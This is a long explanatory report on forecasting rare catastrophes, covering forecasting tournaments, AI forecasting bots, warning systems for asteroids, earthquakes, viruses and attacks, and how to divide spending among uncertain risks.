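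Individual forecasters nonetheless failed to beat two formulas that required no judgement, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and "no change" is a good answer to both. It would also have been a good answer to almost any question about pandemics in the years before 2020. Beating these formulas is therefore a poor test of whether someone can foresee a catastrophe, though failing to beat them is still a disappointing result for people chosen for their skill or knowledge.

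Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a forecast of no change, but it was not more accurate than trend extrapolation. Taking the median helps because individual errors partly cancel, but it cannot correct an error that most forecasters share, as they did on AI.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
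|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results all depended on how fast AI improved in general, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Treating them as independent would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence. Even the experts gave the outcomes an average probability of only about 25%.

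On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In each of these cases, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The two groups' similar overall scores may partly reflect the mix of questions.

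### Whose long-range estimates deserve more weight?

Correlations between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but it did not.

The experts were not worse forecasters than the superforecasters in this tournament, so a planner cannot dismiss their higher figures for that reason, or dismiss the superforecasters' figures because they know less about the subject. The result does not show that skill is irrelevant to long-run forecasts, though, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and concern about extinction would appear as 0.15, which is barely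 distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people.

The short-run questions also did little to show which group judges the risks themselves better. The groups differed sevenfold on the chance of nuclear extinction but almost agreed about the next few years. Superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, and the four nuclear experts who answered gave 2%. No such attack happened, which hardly favours either forecast. Their forecasts for 2030 are 4% and 4.5%, so that result will not do much to separate them either.

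Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, favour the lower estimates. Within both groups, participants with better scores tended to think catastrophe less likely. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five AI experts were in that top fifth. If skill at predicting forecasts carries over to predicting events, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, which could explain their higher scores without any special insight into AI.

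The disagreement also affected priorities less than the estimates would suggest. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. They may have thought AI risk was underfunded at the time.

### Answers that depend on the question

A planner needs to know whether people's stated probabilities reflect what they believe before asking whose small probabilities are right. Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of known odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate was 1 in 15 million, which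 is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The format and the examples changed at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each affected the answers. Asking for percentages may lead people to give whole numbers between 1 and 99, while showing them several tiny probabilities may lead them to give tiny ones. Neither answer is good evidence of what respondents really believed, because most had probably never thought of a number before taking the survey.

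An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on its announcement, expected the format to have a smaller effect in the tournament because experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of 750. The tournament's background material may also have influenced participants. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. Running the "1 in X" version with experts and superforecasters would show how much their estimates depend on the format.

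Lists of possible causes introduce another distortion. Engineers estimate the risk of reactor accidents using fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how often each would be the cause.

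People who saw the full fault tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without those three branches. They would have put about 47% under "all other problems" if they had noticed what was missing, but they put 14% there and gave most of the rest to the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to missing branches.

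Some of that shift could be reasonable, since a person who finds no branch for the ignition might count an ignition fault as an engine problem. But this does not easily explain all of it, because vandalism does not belong under any of the remaining branches. The British pandemic scenarios also omitted a large pandemic of something other than influenza, and nothing in them would have drawn planners' attention to the omission.

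People also give a cause more weight when it is split into parts, because naming each part brings more examples to mind. In the car experiment, people attributed more of the failures to a branch when it was divided into two. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found the same effect with causes of death. On average, people put the chance that a random death in the United States had an unnatural cause at 32%, but separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. The true figure for all unnatural causes was about 8%.

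A planner can therefore raise the apparent risk of pandemics without any new evidence, by splitting one entry into influenza, coronaviruses, engineered viruses and laboratory accidents. The effect is worse if people are reluctant to give estimates below 1%. If they give ten remote hazards 1% each, the implied chance that at least one will happen is roughly 10%, even if the true chance is far smaller.

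The superforecasters' figures show the opposite pattern. Their medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. The gap, which is more than half of the total, hints that superforecasters left room for causes the tournament did not ask about, but only weakly, because medians from separate questions need not add up. A simple safeguard is to ask each forecaster for the total and the parts separately, then have them explain any difference.

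### Do yes-or-no forecasts miss what matters?

Taleb has a more basic objection to forecasting tournaments. He argues that when the sizes of events have a heavy tail, people's losses depend on how large an event is, so the probability that it will happen is not what they need to know. A yes-or-no question does not distinguish an epidemic with one million deaths from one with a hundred million. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2022) applied this argument to pandemics in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* and criticised the idea that sports-like tournaments could measure skill at judging extreme risks.

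The power law makes the objection precise. If sizes above a threshold K follow a power law with tail exponent α, and α is above 1, the average size of an event that passes the threshold is

K · α / (α − 1)

Suppose a forecaster correctly says there is a 2% chance of an epidemic next year that kills more than a million people. The forecaster gets the same perfect score whatever α is, although α changes the expected loss. If α is 1.5, such an epidemic kills three million people on average, and the expected loss is 60,000 deaths. If α is 1.1, the average is 11 million and the expected loss is 220,000. If α is 1 or less, both figures depend on where the tail ends.

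Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the research on superforecasters was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, not to measure the tails of such distributions. That purpose required questions with quick answers. They see the two programmes as complementary, as Taleb and Tetlock had recognised in a joint paper in 2013. Superforecasters try to identify as many real threats as they can with few false alarms, while Taleb would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a threat to the whole system.

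They also ask how Taleb can decide which precautions are worth an extreme cost without at least a tacit judgement of probability. Heavy tails raise the value of precaution against both new viruses and asteroids, so somebody who wants to close borders at the first sign of a new virus, but doesn't want equally drastic action whenever an astronomer reports a new asteroid, must think that one danger is more likely than the other.

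A set of yes-or-no questions can also describe a tail. A forecaster can give separate probabilities for epidemics that kill more than one million, ten million and a hundred million people. If α is 1.5, each probability should be about 32 times smaller than the one before, and if α is 1.1, about 13 times smaller. But nobody can score the questions about the largest events, which matter most, within a lifetime. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that it is unclear how much their methods improve judgements of rare, high-impact events. Karger and colleagues, who include Tetlock, also acknowledge limits on what skilled forecasters can do with unprecedented events.

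Tetlock is right that choosing precautions requires estimating both how likely an event is and how large it would be. But Taleb's objection still applies to the evidence, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where the size of the event hardly mattered. A good record on those questions is weak evidence that they can estimate the risk of rare, extreme events.

### AI forecasters

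AI systems have recently caught up with skilled humans on the kind of question superforecasters are known for. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best forecasting bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

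On yes-or-no questions, a lead of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability. A lead of 0.26 means about a quarter of 1% more. A p-value that high for so small a lead implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the comparison does not establish an exact tie. When forecasters were ranked individually in the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Adding weaker bots made the team worse, and the combined forecast of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

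Superforecasters have also lost their lead on ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of forecasters. In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the humans and AI systems having answered different questions, and that adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

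Part of ForecastBench uses questions from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see the current market price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that only copied the price would outrank most of its competitors. Scores on these questions therefore partly measure how well a forecaster uses what other people already know, and forecasters of an unprecedented catastrophe may have no informed crowd to copy.

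The questions on Metaculus are also ordinary. Typical examples from the spring, according to Metaculus, were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. All of them had answers within months, and forecasters could use recent news, company reports and past figures. In the instructions for its own bots, Metaculus reminds them that "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most questions, but it leads to a low estimate just before a catastrophe.

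The professionals and bots shared only 99 questions in the spring, but distinguishing a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1% takes more than a thousand. Metaculus bases its points on the logarithmic score, multiplied by 100. Suppose the bots said 0.1% and the professionals said 1% on 99 questions about possible disasters, and the true probability of each was 1%. If no disaster happened, the bots would lead by 0.9 points per question, more than three times the professionals' actual lead in the summer. A single disaster would put the professionals ahead by about 1.4 points per question.

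The general-purpose models in ForecastBench-Sim overestimated the probability of rare events. The best bots on Metaculus may do better because they search the news and combine many forecasts. But nobody has yet tested these bots, or the professional forecasters they have caught up with, on enough rare events to know how accurate either group is.

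## Which threats give usable warning before they strike?

Some hazards produce an observable change before they strike, so people don't have to rely on a long-run probability. Before a solar storm, the Sun throws off a burst of electrically charged gas, which reaches Earth a couple of days later and can drive damaging currents through power grids. In March 1989, such a storm shut down the whole Hydro-Québec power system in Canada. When grid operators learn of a burst, they now often add generating capacity and prepare to reroute electricity, according to the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022).

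This warning is usable because astronomers can see the burst leave the Sun, physicists understand what it does when it arrives, and two days is longer than operators need to prepare the grid. False alarms are also tolerable, because operators lose only the cost of some extra capacity. Statistical models treat the storms of 1859 and 1921 as 500-year events, although they came only 62 years apart, but operators do not need to know how often such storms occur to prepare for one that is already on its way.

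### How often is an alarm right?

False alarms are a much bigger problem when the event is rare. Suppose a hazard strikes once in 1,000 years on average, and a warning system checks for it every year. The system catches 90% of strikes and gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet years. Over 20,000 years there would be about 20 strikes and 19,980 quiet years, so the system would give 18 correct alarms and 999 false ones:

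18 / (18 + 999) ≈ 1.8%

About 2% of alarms are therefore correct. A planner with fifty such hazards would hear about 2.5 false alarms a year and one correct alarm every 22 years.

Catching more of the strikes would hardly help, because even if the system never missed one, only 2% of its alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%, or about one false alarm in 1,100 quiet years.

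Even so, the probability of a strike is 18 times as high after an alarm as it was before, which can justify a cheap precaution. Often the best response is to check again. If a second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, two alarms in a row mean a 24% chance of a strike. A third such alarm raises the chance to 85%.

Some hazards leave no time to double-check a warning. Japan's earthquake warning system works by detecting an earthquake's first faint tremors, so it may give people only seconds before the strong shaking arrives. On 16 October 2026 it warned a wide area of northern and central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. The actual earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 in Kamchatka, Russia, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The system had forecast shaking of up to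 7, the top of the Japanese scale, but the strongest recorded was 1. The alert disrupted train services before the weather agency cancelled it eight minutes later.

### The asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers can usually recheck whether an asteroid will hit the Earth many times, because they understand gravity well enough to project its orbit years ahead. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that could severely damage the area around an impact. Monitoring centres soon calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

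The table shows how the estimated chance of an impact on that date changed. The January figure is from the European Space Agency (ESA) and the others are NASA's. The sources are BBC Sky at Night Magazine, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) and a NASA announcement (2026).

| Date of estimate | Earth | Moon |
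|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 1.2% | |
| 7 February 2025 | 2.3% | |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| Late February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| After observations in May 2025 | ruled out | 4.3% |
| March 2026 | ruled out | ruled out |

The 3.1% impact probability estimated for asteroid 2024 YR4 was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an asteroid of that size or larger. *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (ESA, 2025) explains that an impact probability often rises before it drops to zero. Early observations leave a long range of positions where the asteroid could be on the day of the possible impact, and the Earth covers a small part of that range. New observations shorten the range, so the Earth takes up a larger share of it as long as the Earth is still inside.

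Suppose 80 asteroids each have a 1.25% chance of hitting the Earth, and each round of observations rules out half of the possible positions. After one round, about 40 are harmless and the other 40 have a 2.5% chance. After two rounds, 20 have a 5% chance. On average one of the original 80 will hit, and its probability keeps rising until it reaches 100%. During the rise, nobody can tell that asteroid from the others not yet ruled out. The rise and fall in 2024 YR4's impact probability didn't mean that astronomers had made a mistake.

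Astronomers nearly ran out of time to observe the asteroid 2024 YR4. A bright full moon prevented observations from 9 to 15 February 2025, and by then the asteroid had faded so much that only large telescopes could follow it. Their observations ruled out an impact with the Earth (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*).

Ruling out an impact on the Moon took another year. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Along the relevant line, the best estimate put the asteroid 269,000 km from the Earth, with a standard error of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if the distance was between 257,870 and 260,500 km. A bell curve with that centre and spread has about 4.2% of its area in that range, which matches the published odds.

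In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again, in the faintest detection of a near-Earth object so far. The best estimate moved by half the old standard error, to 280,610 km, but the new standard error was only 720 km. The nearest point that would mean an impact was now 28 standard errors away.

Without Webb, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028 for another look at the asteroid. In *2024 YR4*, Deen and Lam (2026) found what looked like traces of it in archive images from 2016. These implied that it would pass about 22,000 km from the Moon's centre, close to Webb's figure of 22,900 km, give or take 800.

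Asteroids come closest to meeting all four conditions. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 97 of every 100 alarms at 3% will be false, but a false alarm takes up mostly telescope time, and astronomers can usually rule out an impact years before anyone would have to evacuate. Something can also be done about a real threat. NASA's DART spacecraft shortened the orbit of Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that circles a larger one, by about 33 minutes. In November 2026 a European probe arrived there and photographed a crater the size of a stadium, according to ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026).

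But astronomers can warn only of asteroids they have found. The Chilean telescope spotted 2024 YR4 two days after its closest approach, so an impact in 2024 would have come without warning. Astronomers have catalogued more than 43,000 near-Earth asteroids, but they have found only about 30% of all those between 100 and 300 metres wide. Asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun are a long-standing blind spot, which China hopes to reduce with new spacecraft (Jones, 2026, *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*). New telescopes will find many more small asteroids, but de Wit and colleagues expect a growing share of them to fade before anyone can work out their orbits properly.

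### Earthquakes

Seismologists can estimate how often faults break and map where and how strongly the ground is likely to shake over the next few decades. Engineers use these maps to design buildings and sea walls. The maps don't give the date of an earthquake, because seismologists have nothing like an asteroid's orbit from which to calculate it.

In 2010 the official Japanese forecast gave a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi, on the northeastern coast, within thirty years. The hazard map gave less than a 0.1% chance of strong shaking ("6-lower" on Japan's scale) over the same period. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck offshore, releasing about 150 times as much energy as the forecast one. Its tsunami overtopped ten-metre sea walls and killed more than 19,000 people.

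Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, trace the failure of Japan's hazard map to assumptions that supported one another. The mapmakers divided the offshore trench into segments and assumed they would not break together, but five did in 2011. Most Japanese seismologists also believed magnitude 9 earthquakes could not happen there. An influential 1980 paper had found them only where young sections of the Earth's crust were sinking quickly beneath another plate, and the crust off Japan is old. But that pattern came from too few cases, since fewer than one such earthquake happens per decade worldwide and reliable measurements went back only to about 1950. A 2004 earthquake off Sumatra contradicted the pattern, but the mapmakers had not revised the map by 2011.

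The geologist Koji Minoura and his colleagues had given a better warning in 2001. According to Scientific American's *Japan's Giant Shock Rattles Ideas about Earthquake Behavior*, they studied sand that ancient tsunamis had left on the plain around Sendai and concluded that giant waves arrived every 800 to 1,100 years. The last had come in 869, so they thought the chance of another was high. They were right about the place and roughly right about the size. Their interval put the next tsunami between 1669 and 1969, though, so the warning could justify higher walls or a different site for a power station, but not an evacuation.

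A mistaken map can also make people less safe. The tsunami destroyed the city of Kamaishi's $1.6 billion breakwater. Many of the 935 people who died in the city had time to leave after the warning but stayed because they believed the breakwater would protect them.

Geller, a seismologist in Tokyo, wanted Japan to discard its official earthquake hazard maps. He pointed out that since 1979, the earthquakes that killed ten or more people had all struck places with relatively low official probabilities. But that is a small sample, and a country with many low-risk areas will have earthquakes in some of them. In *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps*, Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2016) used a much longer record, 510 years of shaking, to compare the official maps with a uniform map, which treats the whole country alike, and with maps that shuffled the hazard levels at random.

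The official maps did worse than both on whether the right share of places had shaken harder than predicted, which is close to a test of calibration, but did better on how far the strongest shaking at each place differed from the prediction. This suggests that the maps can somewhat distinguish dangerous places from safer ones, but that their stated hazard levels are unreliable.

Stein later became more optimistic. Maps from several countries had seemed to predict stronger shaking than the historical record contained. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the difference came from the equations for converting old written accounts of shaking into modern units. Stein, a co-author, said in Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually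 occurred* (2024) that he now sees "no fundamental problem" with the maps. The finding answers the charge that the maps exaggerate, but a short record can still omit the largest earthquakes, as it did in 2011.

Scientists still cannot predict the date of a large earthquake. *預測地震有曙光？* (TechNews, 2026) describes a study that used machine learning to search catalogues of small earthquakes and found unusual clusters weeks to months before some large ones. Other large earthquakes had no such precursor. Even if clusters came before every large earthquake, they would not give usable warning if they also often appeared without one following. A city cannot evacuate for months each time, so false alarms would be far more expensive than they are for asteroids.

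### New viruses

Some virologists have proposed cataloguing viruses before they strike, as astronomers do with asteroids. *The Global Virome Project* (Carroll et al., 2018) estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.67 million undiscovered viruses, of which 631,000 to 827,000 might be able to infect people, and that $1.2 billion over ten years would be enough to find most of them. Researchers could then rank the viruses by risk, monitor the places where people are exposed to the most dangerous ones, and start work on tests and vaccines before an outbreak.

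In *Pandemics: spend on surveillance, not prediction*, Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018) agreed that such surveys would teach biologists a great deal about viruses, but expected them to do little to prevent disease. About 250 viruses are known to infect humans, and only a few have caused major epidemics. Whether a virus can spread between people depends on many interactions between virus and host that researchers cannot infer from its genome, and viruses keep evolving after they have been catalogued. Holmes and his co-authors would instead spend the money on monitoring people for disease, especially where they live close to wild or farmed animals, and on sequencing whatever makes them ill.

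Prediction has improved since then. Mollentze, Babayan and Streicker (2021), in *Identifying and prioritizing potential human-infecting viruses from their genome sequences*, trained a model on 861 virus species. When given one virus that infects humans and one not known to, the model ranked the human-infecting virus higher about 77% of the time. It would have rated the Covid-19 virus as relatively high-risk even without data on SARS and its relatives.

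The model does separate riskier viruses from safer ones, but not well enough for a catalogue this large. Of 645 other animal viruses, it put 272 in the high-risk group and 41 in the very high-risk group. At that rate, more than 100,000 of 1.67 million viruses would fall in the very high-risk group. The model also predicts only whether a virus can infect people, and most viruses that can do so never cause a pandemic.

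Later results are mixed. Kawasaki, Suzuki and Hamada (2025), in *Hidden challenges in evaluating spillover risk of zoonotic viruses using machine learning models*, used more data, from 26 virus families, and a model already trained on many genetic sequences. The model performed better overall, but they found that current models still fail to flag some dangerous lineages, including the one that contains the Covid-19 virus. Grange and colleagues (2021) ranked that virus second among 887, behind Lassa virus, but they published the ranking more than a year into the pandemic.

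Searching for viruses also carries risks that searching for asteroids doesn't. A researcher may catch a virus while collecting samples, and a terrorist could use a public ranking of viruses to choose which ones to make. The American aid agency USAID began a $125 million virus-hunting programme in 2021 and ended it in 2023, after critics raised such concerns.

Surveillance gives warning only after people are infected. Holmes posted the genome of the Covid-19 virus online on behalf of his Chinese colleagues in January 2020, within weeks of doctors noticing the first cases, but by then the virus was already spreading. Earlier detection would still help a lot. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found a month sooner is 64 times smaller. Surveillance also has far fewer viruses to consider, because it is limited to those already making people ill. Holmes and his co-authors have the better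 case on how to identify the next pandemic.

### Pearl Harbor and September 11

Human attackers, unlike asteroids and viruses, hide their intentions and may change their plans if they think somebody has noticed. The classic study of this problem is *Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, on the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941. She argued that American officials had plenty of clues that pointed to the attack ("signals"), but these were lost among the much larger number that pointed elsewhere ("noise").

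In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in each of five areas of Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers read the message. Japanese consulates were also reporting on ships at other ports, so officials would have expected such messages whether Japan was planning to attack Hawaii or just keeping track of the American fleet. The message was therefore weak evidence of a planned attack, though it looks damning now.

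Washington expected war, and on 27 November 1941 it sent commanders a warning that named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets. Japan did attack the Philippines and land troops in Thailand within hours of Pearl Harbor. In Hawaii, the army was guarding against sabotage. On the morning of the attack, radar operators there detected the approaching planes, but an officer took them for American bombers due from California.

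Wohlstetter knew that hindsight makes signals stand out. The historian David Kahn later objected that she had still overestimated them, since no message the Americans had read mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. If he is right, better analysis could not have done much, and the United States needed better sources. Both explanations probably apply. The clues supported a general alert in the Pacific, and perhaps air patrols around Hawaii, but they were not enough to predict an attack on Pearl Harbor that morning.

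*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) found that failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management preceded the attacks of September 11, 2001, and called the failure of imagination the most important. That summer, intelligence agencies received many reports of a coming attack, most of which suggested it would happen overseas. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors.

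The 9/11 Commission described how analysts after Pearl Harbor learned to guard against surprise attack. They imagined how an enemy might attack, worked out what preparations would be visible, collected intelligence on those preparations and built defences against the most dangerous possibilities. Nobody had done this systematically for hijacked aircraft used as weapons. Doing so would have given analysts a reason to look for suspicious flight students, and they might have connected the FBI's Phoenix memo about such students with Zacarias Moussaoui's arrest in Minnesota.

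But each scenario analysts imagine adds its own list of suspicious signs, most of which will have innocent explanations, so fifty scenarios create the same problem as the fifty alarm systems. The judge Richard Posner, who reviewed the 9/11 Commission's report in 2004, thought its account relied heavily on hindsight.

The evidence of bad management is easier to accept. The CIA learned in March 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom it had been tracking as a suspected terrorist, had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not have him watchlisted until late August 2001, less than three weeks before he helped hijack one of the planes. People could have seen that the FBI should be looking for him without imagining the plot.

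### Can people recognise the right warning?

Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House before September 11, had warned repeatedly about bin Laden's network. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R. P. Eddy argue that people can recognise experts like him before the disaster. The book calls these experts Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

*Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (Clarke and Eddy, 2017) compares cases in which an expert's warning came true, including Hurricane Katrina, Bernard Madoff's fraud and the Fukushima accident. The typical "Cassandra", the book's name for such an expert, relies on data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. The disaster usually has no recent precedent, nobody is clearly in charge of preventing it, and critics dismiss the warning without addressing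 the evidence.

Because Clarke and Eddy started from warnings that came true, they cannot tell what share of mistaken experts fit the same description, and the description's usefulness depends on that share. Imagine 1,000 experts who each warn of a disaster within ten years, 20 of whom are right. Suppose that 90% of those 20 fit the description, and so do half of the other 980. Then 18 correct experts and 490 mistaken ones fit it. A warning from an expert who fits would be right 3.5% of the time, compared with 2% for all warnings. If only 5% of the mistaken experts fit, the figure would be 27%.

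One of their own examples suggests it could be high. The banking analyst Meredith Whitney was right about the weakness of American banks in 2007. In December 2010 she predicted that fifty to a hundred or more American cities and other local authorities would default within a year, costing investors hundreds of billions of dollars. She was still an independent-minded expert who relied on data, and critics attacked her again, but the wave of defaults did not happen.

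The second half of *Warnings* is a fairer test of Clarke and Eddy's method, because it applies the method to seven warnings that had not yet come true, about AI, pandemics, sea-level rise, nuclear winter, asteroids, gene editing and the hacking of connected devices. A pandemic followed within three years. But pandemics have come at a rate of about 4% a year since 1900, and at that rate anyone who warned of one in 2017 had a 31% chance of being right by 2026. Most of the other warnings concern dangers that could take decades to appear, so they can't yet count for or against the method.

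To test the list properly, someone would have to record many warnings as people make them, note which ones fit the description, and later compare how often each group was right. Until then, the list is more useful for explaining why people ignore warnings than for deciding which to believe, because experts who are wrong also get ignored, usually for good reason.

In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a government panel that the safety review of the Fukushima plant had left out the tsunami of 869. His evidence was the same kind of sand deposit that Minoura had studied. Because the panel could have sent other geologists to check this evidence, it was a much better reason to take him seriously than his resemblance to earlier Cassandras.

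## How should effort be divided among many uncertain risks?

Governments have to divide their money among hazards before anyone knows which will strike. The standard rule in economics is to spend each extra dollar where it reduces the expected loss most. For any one hazard, that reduction is

probability × harm × share of the loss that the extra spending would prevent

People often rank risks by multiplying probability by severity, without considering how much additional spending would reduce the harm. Suppose hazard A kills 10,000 people a year on average, and governments already spend so much on it that another $100 million would cut the toll by only 1%. Hazard B kills 1,000 a year, hardly anyone works on it, and the same money would cut its toll by 30%. The $100 million would save 100 lives a year if spent on A and 300 if spent on B, even though A kills ten times as many people. As spending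 on B grows, the cheapest ways to reduce its toll run out, and at some point the next dollar does more good on A.

Supervolcanoes and asteroids show how much the third term can matter. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, estimates that the largest volcanic eruptions happen about once every 15,000 years. Asteroids about 300 metres wide, which could devastate a country, hit Earth about once every 100,000 years. The study found no credible way to prevent an eruption, but a spacecraft might deflect an asteroid if astronomers found it early enough. Money for prevention should therefore go to asteroids first, even though the eruptions are more frequent.

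Spending on a neglected hazard is often worthwhile because nobody has yet taken the cheapest measures. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, compared with billions on making AI more capable. But people also neglect some hazards because nothing seems to work against them, so low spending is only weak evidence that more would help.

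If one hazard is vastly more likely than the rest, its probability outweighs every other factor. The same paper gives the example of two extinction risks, one of 1 in 100,000 a year and the other of 1 in 10 billion. Cutting the larger risk by a tenth would do 20,000 times as much good as halving the smaller one. But for hazards that have never occurred, a gap that wide between two probability estimates may be mostly error.

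### The optimizer's curse

Errors are a particular problem at the top of a ranking. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average turn out worse than they expected, even if none of the estimates is biased. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated as well as options that are good. In their simplest example, which the forum reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85.

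The effect is much larger for probabilities that may be wrong by a factor of ten. Imagine 20 hazards that each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of striking in any year. Analysts estimate each chance separately, and their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. About two-thirds of the estimates are then within a factor of ten of the truth. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the middle, and

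10^1.87 ≈ 74

The top hazard therefore appears to have a chance of about 0.7% a year, and the bottom one about 1 in 740,000. A planner would think one was more than 5,000 times as likely as the other, although the two are identical. With 50 hazards instead of 20, the highest estimate would typically be about 180 times too high. Errors this large are plausible, since the two estimates for laboratory influenza research were even further apart.

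Real hazards differ, and the curse weakens as the true differences between them grow. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 because a simulation error had produced wrong figures for this effect, but the corrected figures show the same pattern.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the planner would have expected without it. On a logarithmic scale, the adjusted estimate is

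average + w × (estimate − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the spread of the true probabilities and σ is the typical error in the estimates. If the hazards differ little and the errors are large, w is close to zero and the planner should mostly ignore the differences between estimates. The table uses the same errors as before, with σ equal to one power of ten.

| Typical spread of true probabilities | w | An estimate 74 times the average becomes | An estimate 1,000 times the average becomes |
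|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| A factor of 3 | 0.2 | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| A factor of 10 | 0.5 | 8.6 times | 32 times |
| A factor of 100 | 0.8 | 31 times | 250 times |

(These are median values. The mean, which the expected-loss rule requires, is higher, but by the same factor for every hazard in a row.)

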